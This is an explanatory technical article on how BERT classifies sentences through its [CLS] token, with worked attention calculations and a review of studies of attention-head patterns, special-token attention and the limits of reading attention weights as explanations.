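# The classification token and the attention heads of BERT in sentence classification

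## How BERT turns a sentence into a label

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that converts text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced it in *BERT* (2018), reporting record results on eleven language tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering questions about a passage. BERT is a transformer, a network that builds each word's vector by mixing in the vectors of other words. It computes the proportions of this mix, called attention weights, anew for each input. BERT is also an encoder, meaning that each word can draw on the words both to its left and to its right. In the GPT models, a word can draw only on the words before it, which suits those models to writing text.

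Sentence classification means giving one label to a whole text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a review. BERT adds a token called [CLS] (for "classification") to the start of every input, and a small classifier computes the label from that token's final vector alone. Information from the words can therefore affect the label only by reaching [CLS] through attention. Researchers can inspect the attention weights, which in BERT-base come from 144 separate units called attention heads. BERT-base is the smaller of the two original models and the subject of most research. Many people have hoped the weights would show both what BERT has learned about language and which words decided a given label. How much the weights can reveal depends on where they enter the calculation, which a two-word review is enough to illustrate.

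### From text to vectors

A preprocessing step turns the review "great film" into four tokens: [CLS], "great", "film" and [SEP]. The separator token [SEP] ends each segment of text, so an input of two sentences has the form [CLS] A [SEP] B [SEP]. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces and splits rarer words into several of them. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word.

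Each token then gets a starting vector, or embedding, of 768 numbers. This is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the word piece, one for its position in the input, and one for its segment (A or B). [CLS] is always the first token of segment A, so its starting vector is the same for every input. Its final vector differs between inputs only because of the other tokens.

### Inside a layer

The four vectors pass through 12 layers, which share a design but have their own learned weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes this design, which BERT follows closely. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

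BERT-base has 12 attention heads per layer. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the one draws on the other. The value is what the token offers to be mixed in. In the token-by-token notation of Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, with the scaling factor from the original transformer put back in, the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ and the head's output for token $i$ are

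$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, 64. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials for that token, so the weights are all positive and each token's weights sum to 1. The weights for every pair of tokens form a square table, the attention map, with one row for each token that is attending.

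Suppose that in one head the dot products of the [CLS] query with the four tokens' keys are 8, 16, 4 and 12. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives scores of 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5. The rest of the calculation for the [CLS] row follows, with invented value vectors of two numbers instead of 64.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.17 | (1, 0) | (0.17, 0) |
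| great | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.46 | (2, 1) | (0.91, 0.46) |
| film | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.10 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.30) |
| [SEP] | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.28 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.03, 0.03) |
| Total | | 16.24 | 1 | | (1.11, 0.79) |

(The last column uses the unrounded weights, which is why 2 × 0.46 appears as 0.91.) The head's output for [CLS] is the vector (1.11, 0.79), and most of it comes from "great". [SEP] has almost three times the weight of "film" but contributes far less, because its value vector is close to zero. The weights alone therefore don't show how much each token contributes. This matters a good deal for [SEP], which gets a lot of attention in the real model.

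Without the division by 8, the softmax would act on 8, 16, 4 and 12, and "great" would get 98% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the scaling because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which slows learning.

The 12 heads of a layer do all this side by side, each with its own matrices, so that [CLS] can draw mainly on "great" in one head and mainly on [SEP] in another. The layer joins their 12 outputs end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. It then adds the token's incoming vector. This addition is the residual connection, and because of it a token carries its own earlier content forward even when its heads contribute next to nothing. The feed-forward step follows: it expands each token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and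 shrinks the result back to 768. A second residual connection surrounds this step. With $x$ for the incoming vectors,

$$a = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{MultiHead}(x)), \qquad x' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(a + \mathrm{FFN}(a)),$$

where LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. Both the feed-forward step and the rescaling treat every token separately. Only attention moves anything from one token to another.

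### From the final vector to the label

After the twelfth layer each of the four tokens has a final vector, and the classifier discards three of them. It keeps the one for [CLS], which Devlin and colleagues write as $C$. For a task with $K$ possible labels they add a single matrix $W$ with $K$ rows of 768 numbers and compute the label probabilities as

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{text}) = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top}).$$

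If the review's scores were 2.0 for "positive" and −1.0 for "negative", the softmax would turn them into probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05.

In practice there is one more layer, which Devlin and colleagues leave out of their description. Hugging Face's *BERT* page, the documentation of a widely used software version of the model, calls its result the "pooler output": the final [CLS] vector after a linear layer and a tanh function, which squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The name is a little misleading, since this layer does not pool anything across tokens. It takes [CLS] alone. The full path is then

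$$p = \tanh(W_p C + b_p), \qquad P(\text{label} \mid \text{text}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W p + b).$$

People studying attention can easily forget these last steps. *DecompX* (2023), which splits a prediction into shares for the individual words, criticises earlier methods for stopping at the final [CLS] vector, because their scores would stay the same if someone replaced the classifier. Information may well reach [CLS] but have no effect on the label because $W$ gives it no weight.

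### How training shapes the [CLS] vector

BERT is trained in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia, and combines two tasks.

In masked-word prediction, the training procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random, and the model has to predict them from the context. A mask token replaces the chosen piece 80% of the time, so "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is [MASK]". A random word replaces it 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and it stays unchanged the remaining 10%. This mixture keeps the model from depending on the mask token, which never occurs in later use.

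In next-sentence prediction, the input contains two stretches of text. Half the time, the second follows the first in the source. Otherwise, it comes from elsewhere in the corpus. For example, a sentence about a man going to a store might be paired with one about him buying a gallon of milk, or with one about penguins. The model uses the final [CLS] vector to predict whether the second text follows the first. After training, BERT is right 97% to 98% of the time.

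Of BERT's two pre-training tasks, only next-sentence prediction trains the final [CLS] vector to contain information about the text as a whole. Masked-word prediction uses the final vector at each masked word's own position. Because [CLS] is never masked, as Clark and colleagues point out, these predictions don't use its final vector. The task still trains the matrices that produce this vector, because all tokens share them. It also affects [CLS] in the first eleven layers, because a masked word can draw on it in the next layer up. But the task's score does not depend on what the final [CLS] vector contains.

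Next-sentence prediction rewards a rather narrow skill, since the words near the boundary may be enough to judge whether two passages belong together. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) traced which tokens contribute to [CLS] in a set of sentence pairs and found the largest contributions immediately before and after the [SEP] between the two sentences, as one would expect from a model trained on this task. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that $C$, the final [CLS] vector, is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. That warning leaves open whether it becomes a good one afterwards.

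This further training is called fine-tuning. The model starts with its pre-trained weights and a new matrix $W$ of random entries, and learns from labelled examples of one task. For a two-way choice, $W$ adds only 1,536 parameters to the existing 110 million, but fine-tuning adjusts all of them, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Each example pushes the final [CLS] vector towards whatever separates the labels. Devlin and colleagues needed three passes over the data, which took at most an hour on one Google Cloud TPU. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the heads of a fine-tuned classifier are not exactly those of the pre-trained model, which Clark and colleagues examined.

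Fine-tuning can apparently make up for most of what next-sentence prediction provides. When Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT-base without next-sentence prediction, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 88.4% to 84.9% on a question-answering task, but only from 92.7% to 92.6% on film reviews.

### The tasks

Both tasks come from GLUE, a collection that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Most studies of BERT's heads use some or all of it. Only eight of its nine tasks matter here, because Devlin and colleagues left out the ninth, WNLI, over problems in how it was built. The scores are the ones they report for BERT-base on the test sets.

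| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | 93.5 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical English | 8,500 | 52.1 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 392,000 | 84.6 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 108,000 | 90.5 |
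| RTE | whether one sentence entails another, yes or no | 2,500 | 66.4 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,500 | 88.9 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 363,000 | 71.2 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 5,700 | 85.8 |

The scores are not all on the same scale. Those for SST-2, MNLI, QNLI and RTE are percentages of correct answers, but MRPC and QQP use F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and STS-B uses a rank correlation with human ratings. The CoLA score is also a correlation, on which uninformed guessing gets 0, so 52.1 is well above chance. RTE has two labels in roughly equal numbers, so guessing would get about 50%, and 66.4% is not very far above that. RTE also has so few training examples that a change of a point or two is weak evidence of a real difference. The STS-B label is a number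 rather than a category, so its classifier has a single output and no softmax.

### Which attention weights can affect the label

Tokens exchange information only through attention, and the classifier takes only the final vector of [CLS]. We can work out some of what the attention weights can and cannot show from these two facts, without any experiment.

Start with layer 12. The final [CLS] vector depends on the [CLS] vector that layer 11 produced, which the residual connection carries forward, and on the outputs of the 12 heads for [CLS]. Each of those outputs is a sum of value vectors with the weights of the [CLS] row. The row for "film" in the same head also produces an output, but that output goes into the final vector of "film", which the classifier discards. One could replace every other row in the last layer with random numbers and the label probabilities would not move at all. For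 "great film" the 12 heads of the last layer compute 192 weights, and 48 of them can matter. With 128 tokens the share drops below 1%. (The other tokens still count in the last layer, of course, through their keys and values. It is only what they attend to that no longer makes a difference.)

*NarrowBERT* (2023) saves computation in classification by computing queries for [CLS] alone in the later attention layers. In ordinary BERT, this shortcut leaves the label unchanged only if it is limited to the last layer. NarrowBERT starts applying it in an earlier layer, so it is a different model that needs its own training.

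In BERT's last layer, a word's attention to [CLS] cannot affect the label. This creates a difficulty for *Learning to Explain* (2026), which trains a small network to recognise important words from the last-layer attention of BERT-base. For each word, the network takes 24 numbers: the weight from [CLS] to the word in each of the 12 heads, and the weight from the word to [CLS] in each. The paper includes the second 12 on the grounds that a word may matter because it "contextualizes itself relative to the task". Although these 12 weights do not influence the prediction, they may still correlate with importance, since they are computed from the same layer-11 vectors as the first 12.

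This restriction does not apply in the first eleven layers. Suppose that in layer 11 "film" draws heavily on "great", so that its vector now also encodes that the film is good. In layer 12, [CLS] draws heavily on "film". The sentiment reaches the classifier, even though the last [CLS] row shows a large weight on "film" and perhaps hardly any on "great". The decisive row is the one for "film" in layer 11. Any token can pass on information in this way, so any row in layers 1 to 11 can affect the label. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024), a mathematical study of how a single attention layer finds the one informative token in an input, notes the same limitation in its own method, since considering only the [CLS] output is valid for one layer but not for a stack of them.

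The last-layer [CLS] row contains all the weights with which [CLS] draws on other positions in the final step. It does not show which words the content at those positions came from, because the eleven earlier layers can mix content between positions. How much mixing actually occurs has to be measured.

All of this assumes that the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector. Some variants use more. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025), for example, adds vectors from other tokens and from several layers. When a classifier uses the final vectors of other tokens, those tokens' attention rows in the last layer also affect the label.

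### Newer encoders

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a survey of models that make quick decisions without generating text, highlights two successors to BERT that keep the [CLS] design. RoBERTa trains for longer on more data and drops next-sentence prediction, so the final vector of its first token isn't trained as a summary until fine-tuning. DeBERTa changes how attention scores are computed. It keeps a token's content and relative position in separate vectors and adds up their interactions, whereas BERT sums everything into one vector at the start.

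Most studies of attention heads have nevertheless stayed with BERT-base, and *Learning to Explain* shows that this was still common in 2026. The argument about the last layer applies to any encoder that classifies from a single token. Findings about what particular heads do, however, are specific to one set of trained weights. There is no reason to expect head 10 of layer 8 to have the same function in DeBERTa, where even the formula for the attention scores is different.

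## Surveys of where BERT's heads look

For every input, BERT-base produces 144 attention maps, one per head. The simplest way to study them is to collect the maps for many inputs and describe the patterns that recur. Clark and colleagues did this in 2019 for the pre-trained model, using 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment contained two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. Such a survey requires no grammatical annotation or changes to the model.

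### Positions, special tokens and punctuation

Some heads, called positional heads, attend mainly to a fixed relative position, regardless of what the words mean. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, give on average more than half of their attention to the previous token. In "great film", such a head would make "film" attend mainly to "great". Five other heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, give on average more than half of their attention to the next token. Few heads make a token attend much to itself. Doing so may be unnecessary because the residual connection already carries the token's vector forward.

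Much more of the attention goes to a few very common tokens. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the early layers attend heavily to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the last layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] gets over half of all attention. It occurs twice in a 128-token segment, so it would get only about 1.6% if the heads spread their attention evenly. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function doesn't apply. They saw a similar pattern in the version of BERT that ignores capital letters, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

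Later work mostly confirms this order. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks. On every task, attention shifted from [CLS] in earlier layers to [SEP] in later ones. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports that attention in BERT-base always focuses on [CLS] in the early layers and on [SEP] in the middle layers. XLM-RoBERTa, a larger multilingual encoder, showed the same split between its opening and closing tokens.

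Findings for the last layers are less consistent. *What are you sinking?* describes [SEP] as the focus there too, while Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, again found a focus on full stops and commas. Their paper also describes the middle layers as centred on each token's neighbourhood and does not mention a peak at [SEP]. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of tokens that attract attention whatever the input, places the attention to both [CLS] and [SEP] in BERT's deeper layers, which makes the original finding about [CLS] less clear.

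The shares also vary with the kind of text. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) compared Java code with English and found much less attention to [CLS] and [SEP] in code. It takes this as a sign that the [CLS] vector cannot capture a piece of code efficiently, but that doesn't follow, because attention *to* [CLS], a column of the attention map, measures how much the other tokens draw on it, while the information [CLS] collects depends on its row. A head could place no attention on [CLS] and still pass it information from every other token.

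### Focused and broad attention

Clark and colleagues also measured how widely each head spreads its attention. They used entropy, which for a row of attention weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i .$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. Entropy is 0 if one token gets all the attention, and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if all $n$ tokens get equal attention. For 128 tokens the maximum is 4.85 nats. The [CLS] row worked out earlier for "great film", with weights of 0.17, 0.46, 0.10 and 0.28, has an entropy of about 1.2 nats out of a possible 1.39, so its attention is rather broad.

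Some heads, especially in the lower layers, have very high entropy and typically give no single word more than 10% of their attention. The output of such a head is close to an average of the value vectors of the whole text. Clark and colleagues compare it to a bag of vectors, because it says roughly which words are present but little about their arrangement. (The last-layer [CLS] row is broad as well, at 3.89 nats.)

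Low entropy is harder to interpret. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, point out that it combines two separate things. If $s$ is the share of a dominant token such as [SEP], and $\pi$ describes how the head divides the rest among the other tokens, then

$$H(p) = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi),$$

where $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the two-way split between $s$ and $1-s$. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to one [SEP] and divides the other 40% perfectly evenly among 127 tokens. Its entropy is only 2.6 nats, although it shows no preference at all between words. Since the middle layers of BERT give so much attention to [SEP], low entropy in those layers is no evidence that their heads pick out particular words.

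### Five types of attention map

Kovaleva and colleagues looked through attention maps from pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT models and found that most had one of a few shapes.

| Type | Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | one or more dark columns | all tokens attend to the same few tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP] |
| Diagonal | a dark line next to the main diagonal | each token attends to the previous or next one |
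| Vertical and diagonal | both of these | a mixture of the two |
| Block | dark squares | tokens attend within their own sentence, in inputs of two sentences |
| Heterogeneous | no fixed shape | the pattern changes from input to input |

To estimate how common each type is, they labelled about 400 maps from the fine-tuned models by hand and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps. They then applied it to up to 1,000 validation examples from each of the seven tasks. The share of maps classified as heterogeneous ranged from 32% for MRPC to 61% for QQP.

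Kovaleva and colleagues were interested in the share of heterogeneous maps because a head that responds to grammar or meaning should produce different maps for different sentences. But they present this share only as an upper bound on the heads that could be linguistically informative. The heterogeneous category contains every map without one of the other four shapes, so a head whose attention varies for no linguistic reason would count in full. The classifier uses only the shape of a map, so it cannot distinguish such a head from one that links verbs to their objects.

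The bound is also limited to information beyond adjacency and special tokens, as Kovaleva and colleagues note. When they searched for heads that link verbs with subjects or nouns with pronouns, the candidates had diagonal maps. Grammatically related words in English are often adjacent, so a diagonal map may reflect grammar, position or both. The bound therefore doesn't show that at least 39% of the maps for QQP contain nothing of linguistic interest.

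In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) describe this result by stating that fewer than half of the heads show the heterogeneous pattern, which doesn't fit the 61% for QQP.

Kovaleva and colleagues had expected some of the vertical stripes to fall on words that matter for the task, so they measured each head's attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words. Fine-tuning increased some heads' attention to a few of these, such as negation words after training on QNLI, or nouns and direct objects after MRPC, RTE or QQP. But the weights were negligible next to those for [CLS] and [SEP].

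They also compared each head's attention maps before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP. A survey of the pre-trained model is therefore a better guide to a classifier's early layers than to its last two.

### Do the types hold up?

Researchers who label types of head by hand may be imposing those types. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, instead used a standard clustering method to sort the 384 heads of BERT-large (24 layers of 16) into four groups. They described each head by 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 examples from a question-answering dataset: its attention to [CLS], [SEP], commas, full stops, the attending token itself, and tokens in each of 16 bands of increasing distance.

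- Dense heads spread their attention widely and occur mainly in the first layers. They make up about a quarter of the total.
- Diagonal heads, also about a quarter, attend to nearby tokens and occur in almost all layers.
- Heads that mix dense and vertical patterns are the largest group, at 34%, and are most common in the middle layers.
- Vertical heads attend mostly to special tokens and punctuation. They account for 13% and occur mainly in the higher layers.

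The groups resemble those of Kovaleva and colleagues, except for the block type, which these 21 numbers cannot capture. They are also stable, with 94% to 96% of the assignments unchanged when Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering with random halves of the data. The choice of four groups is less well supported, because three or five groups were also stable, although the researchers could not interpret them.

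Both studies put each map or head into exactly one group. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, allowed several roles per head and tested each role separately, on BERT-base models fine-tuned for QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2. For each role they listed the tokens that a head in that role should attend to. A "delimiter" head should attend to [CLS] and [SEP], for instance, and a "local" head to tokens at most two places away. They then computed

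$$\beta = \frac{\text{average weight on the listed tokens}}{\text{average weight on all tokens}} .$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. Pande and colleagues assigned a head a role only if a statistical test over 1,000 inputs showed a mean score above 3. They needed the test because scores vary a lot between inputs, and a few extreme scores can raise the average of a head that usually does something else.

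On average over the four tasks, 73% of heads qualified as delimiter heads and 9% had no role. Roles often overlapped. For example, 71% of the heads that favoured grammatically related words were also local heads. This supports the suspicion that a diagonal attention map can hide a grammatical pattern, or what looks like one.

The 73% figure depends heavily on the threshold, though. In an input of 128 tokens with one [CLS] and two [SEP], the average weight is 1/128, so a head counts as a "delimiter head" once these three tokens together get more than 9/128, or about 7%, of its attention. Such a head may still give most of its attention to ordinary words.

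### Which heads resemble each other

Instead of naming types, one can measure how similar any two heads are. Clark and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two rows of attention weights $p$ and $q$ through their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q).$$

The divergence is 0 if the rows are identical. If they give weight to no tokens in common, it reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, because their average is then much more spread out than either row. For each pair of heads, Clark and colleagues summed the divergence over every attending token in the data. They then drew a map with one point per head, placed so that the distances between points matched these sums as closely as possible.

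The heads formed several clusters, often around a behaviour already identified, such as attending to [SEP] or to the next token. Heads in the same layer tended to lie close together. This surprised Clark and colleagues, because earlier work on machine translation had found that models improve if training encourages their heads to behave differently. They suggest that the redundancy may come from a training technique that sets some attention weights to zero at random.

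#### How one token can decide the comparison

Papamichalis and Ruane object that such comparisons depend on whether the special tokens are included, a choice that papers rarely report. Their example has three heads and three tokens, the first of which is a special token:

$$p = (0.90,\ 0.08,\ 0.02), \quad q = (0.70,\ 0.24,\ 0.06), \quad r = (0.90,\ 0.02,\ 0.08).$$

With all three entries, $p$ and $r$ look almost the same, since both give 90% to the special token. To leave that token out, we drop the first entry and rescale the others to sum to 1. For $p$ this gives $(0.08, 0.02)/0.10 = (0.8, 0.2)$, and for $q$ it gives the same result, $(0.24, 0.06)/0.30 = (0.8, 0.2)$. For $r$ it gives the reverse, $(0.2, 0.8)$. By three common measures, $p$ is closer to $r$ when the special token is included and closer to $q$ when it is left out.

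| Measure | $p$ and $q$, all entries | $p$ and $r$, all entries | $p$ and $q$, first dropped | $p$ and $r$, first dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.259 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Cosine similarity (higher is closer) | 0.969 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.471 |

The Jensen–Shannon column for $p$ and $r$ shows why. The two heads favor opposite words, but the words get only 10% of the attention, so the divergence is 0.019 instead of the 0.193 it would be if they got all of it. The measure becomes less sensitive to differences over the words as the special token's share grows.

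Both comparisons are valid. We can keep the special token to compare how two heads distribute all their attention, or drop it to compare which words they prefer. Papamichalis and Ruane propose using the Aitchison distance, which is based on the logarithms of ratios between weights, because its square splits exactly into a part for the special token and a part for the words. The whole distance between $p$ and $q$ (1.10) comes from the special token, while the whole distance between $p$ and $r$ (1.96) comes from the words.

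#### The 2026 reanalysis of BERT

Papamichalis and Ruane then applied the argument to BERT-base, using 512 texts of exactly 128 tokens. Of the 144 heads, 68 gave most of their attention to [SEP] and 12 gave most to [CLS]. They grouped the heads by Jensen–Shannon divergence, once with these tokens included and once without them, and compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The index was between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the number of groups.

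The [SEP] heads account for much of the difference. When the special tokens were included, one cluster closely matched these 68 heads, with an overlap of 0.87 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the special tokens were excluded, the best overlap was below 0.5. So the heads in the most conspicuous group have little in common beyond attending to [SEP].

This is strong evidence that the choice matters, but weaker evidence against the clusters that Clark and colleagues saw. Clark and colleagues compared heads row by row, for the same attending token in the same text, while Papamichalis and Ruane first averaged all of a head's rows into a single profile. Previous-token and next-token heads attend to a different position in every row, so their averages are spread over the whole text. Their profiles therefore look nearly alike, though their attention maps are plainly different. Averaging probably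 removed some of the structure among the words before the clustering began. Papamichalis and Ruane acknowledge that they tested profiles and not individual rows, and repeating the test row by row would settle the matter.

Using a geometric mean may also have inflated the counts of 68 and 12, because it favours a token with a steady share over tokens whose shares vary. In Pythia-70M, a small text-generating model, the geometric mean raised the first token's average share from 8% to 43%.

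Many studies routinely leave out [CLS] and [SEP]. Rogers and colleagues warned in 2020 that conclusions drawn only from attention between words are unwarranted if attention to the special tokens matters for the model's predictions. The reanalysis shows that leaving these tokens out can change even a purely descriptive result.

### From weights to outputs

Even a complete catalogue of attention maps would not show what the heads contribute. Two heads could have identical maps, both attending to the previous token, but pass on different information because each has its own value matrix. One might transmit whether the previous word is plural and the other whether it is a negation. A regular pattern also does not prove that the model uses it. The matrix that combines the 12 heads of a layer can shrink one head's output to almost nothing, and the attention maps would not show this. Determining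 whether a head matters requires changing or removing it and observing the effect on the predictions.

Halevi and colleagues went beyond attention maps and compared the heads' outputs, which include the value vectors. For one head and one text of 128 tokens, they computed the dot product of every pair of tokens' output vectors. The dot product is higher when the head gives two tokens similar outputs, particularly if the vectors are also long.

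In the last layer of the pre-trained model, nearly all heads have similar attention maps, with columns at full stops and commas, but their outputs differ more. Head 8 mostly pairs repeated tokens, however far apart they are. In a text on airport policing, it paired an "airport" near the beginning with another more than a hundred tokens later. The other heads mostly pair tokens that are closer together, on average less than 50 tokens apart, and so usually in the same sentence. Across the layers, similar pairs are scattered over the whole text at first, very close together in the middle layers, and about a sentence's length apart by the end.

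Halevi and colleagues describe head 8 as recognising repeated tokens, but the evidence is a little weaker than that. Two occurrences of "airport" start from the same word-piece vector, so their queries may well be similar, and the head may give them similar outputs without either attending to the other. They also find that each head's strongest pairs tend to involve one particular token, which differs from head to head. This could partly be an effect of vector length, because a very long vector has large dot products with many others.

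Halevi and colleagues also show that averaging attention maps can mislead. When they added up a head's maps over many texts, the sum was concentrated on or right beside the diagonal, even in the last layer, but the maps for single texts had strong columns at the punctuation marks. Punctuation falls in different places in different texts, so its columns blur when the maps are added, whereas even a faint diagonal builds up because it is always in the same place.

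In a sentence classifier, only the [CLS] output of head 8 in the last layer reaches the classifier, so the head's outputs for the two occurrences of "airport" cannot affect the label.

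## Why so much attention goes to special tokens

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, more than half of all attention goes to [SEP], a token with no meaning of its own. There are two main explanations. On the storage reading, [SEP] collects information about its segment, and other tokens attend to it to fetch that information. On the no-op reading, heads attend to [SEP] when they have nothing to do, and hardly any information moves. ("No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.)

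If [SEP] stores a summary of the text, a large attention weight from [CLS] to [SEP] may be how the content of a review reaches the label. But we can mostly ignore that weight if heads attend to [SEP] only when their usual function doesn't apply to the input.

### Why an idle head still attends to something

A head's attention weights for each token sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing in the input is relevant. A head that links objects to their verbs, for example, would have nothing to link for "the" in "she read the book". Spreading the weight evenly would produce the average of all the value vectors, which the residual connection would add to the vector for "the". Putting nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero would change that vector less.

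With the invented numbers for "great film", equal weights of 0.25 give a head output for [CLS] of (0.78, 1.03). With 0.97 on [SEP] and 0.01 on each of the other tokens, the output shrinks to (0.13, 0.14), so the head barely changes [CLS].

[SEP] suits this role because every input contains it and pre-training never masks it, as Clark and colleagues point out. They add that, apart from "the", the most common other tokens are full stops and commas.

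### Three arguments for the no-op reading

Clark and colleagues first looked at what [SEP] itself attends to, and found that more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP]. To store a summary of its segment, [SEP] would have to draw on the words there, so this is good evidence that it collects little information in the layers where it receives the most attention. It is weaker evidence about earlier layers, because the residual connection would carry forward anything [SEP] had picked up there.

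The next argument concerns head 10 of layer 8, in which direct objects attend to their verbs. Words that can't be direct objects because they aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP], as they would if the head were idle. However, this observation comes from inspecting examples, and it doesn't distinguish a head that does nothing from one that sends a standard message. If the value vector of [SEP] were long, every word without a verb to attend to would receive the same message, and later layers could use it.

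*Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a small model with a mechanism it calls "catch, tag, release". In the first layer, [SEP] and every token after it give all their attention to [SEP], which adds the same tag to each of their vectors. The second layer uses the tags to compute an average. The construction proves that a token can attract attention regardless of its content and still pass on something useful. But the tag in the proof is extremely large, so measuring the length of the vector that [SEP] supplies in BERT is a good way to check whether something similar happens in BERT.

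#### The gradient test

For their third argument, Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of the masked-word prediction error with respect to each attention weight, which measures how fast the error changes as the weight changes. The gradients for [SEP] become very small from layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high. They conclude that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

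That conclusion is too strong. Because a head's output is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, the gradient of the error $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j .$$

The gradient is small if the value vector $v_j$ is short, as the no-op reading requires, or if $v_j$ points in a direction that doesn't affect the error. But the gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes to one weight with the others held fixed. In a softmax, any weight that leaves [SEP] has to go to other tokens. If the idle head above moved 0.5 from [SEP] to "great", its output would change by $0.5 \times (1.9, 0.9) = (0.95, 0.45)$, more than five times the length of the original output. The gradient test therefore suggests that what [SEP] supplies hardly matters, but it doesn't show that the attention could go elsewhere without effect. If heads use [SEP] to keep other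 tokens out of their output, moving the attention should have a large effect.

The test also computes its gradients from the masked-word prediction error, which doesn't depend on the final [CLS] vector. The gradients for the [CLS] row of attention weights in the last layer are therefore zero whichever token [CLS] attends to, so they can't show which of those weights affect a label.

### Weight times length

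Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the contribution of each token more directly. They rewrote the output of a head as a sum with one vector per token:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O .$$

Here $x_j$ is the incoming vector of token $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the matrix that combines the outputs of a layer's heads. The contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ is the length of its term in the sum, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, which equals the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times the length of $f(x_j)$.

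A token with a weight of 0.8 can contribute less than one with a weight of 0.1 if the second token's vector is more than eight times as long. Such differences do occur in BERT. In head 4 of layer 2, where lengths vary most, the shortest vector had a length of 0.96 and the longest 12.66. If both occurred in the same text, the contributions would be

$$0.8 \times 0.96 = 0.77 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 12.66 = 1.27 .$$

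This is an extreme case. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths is 22% of their mean, so for most ordinary words the weight is a fair guide to the contribution.

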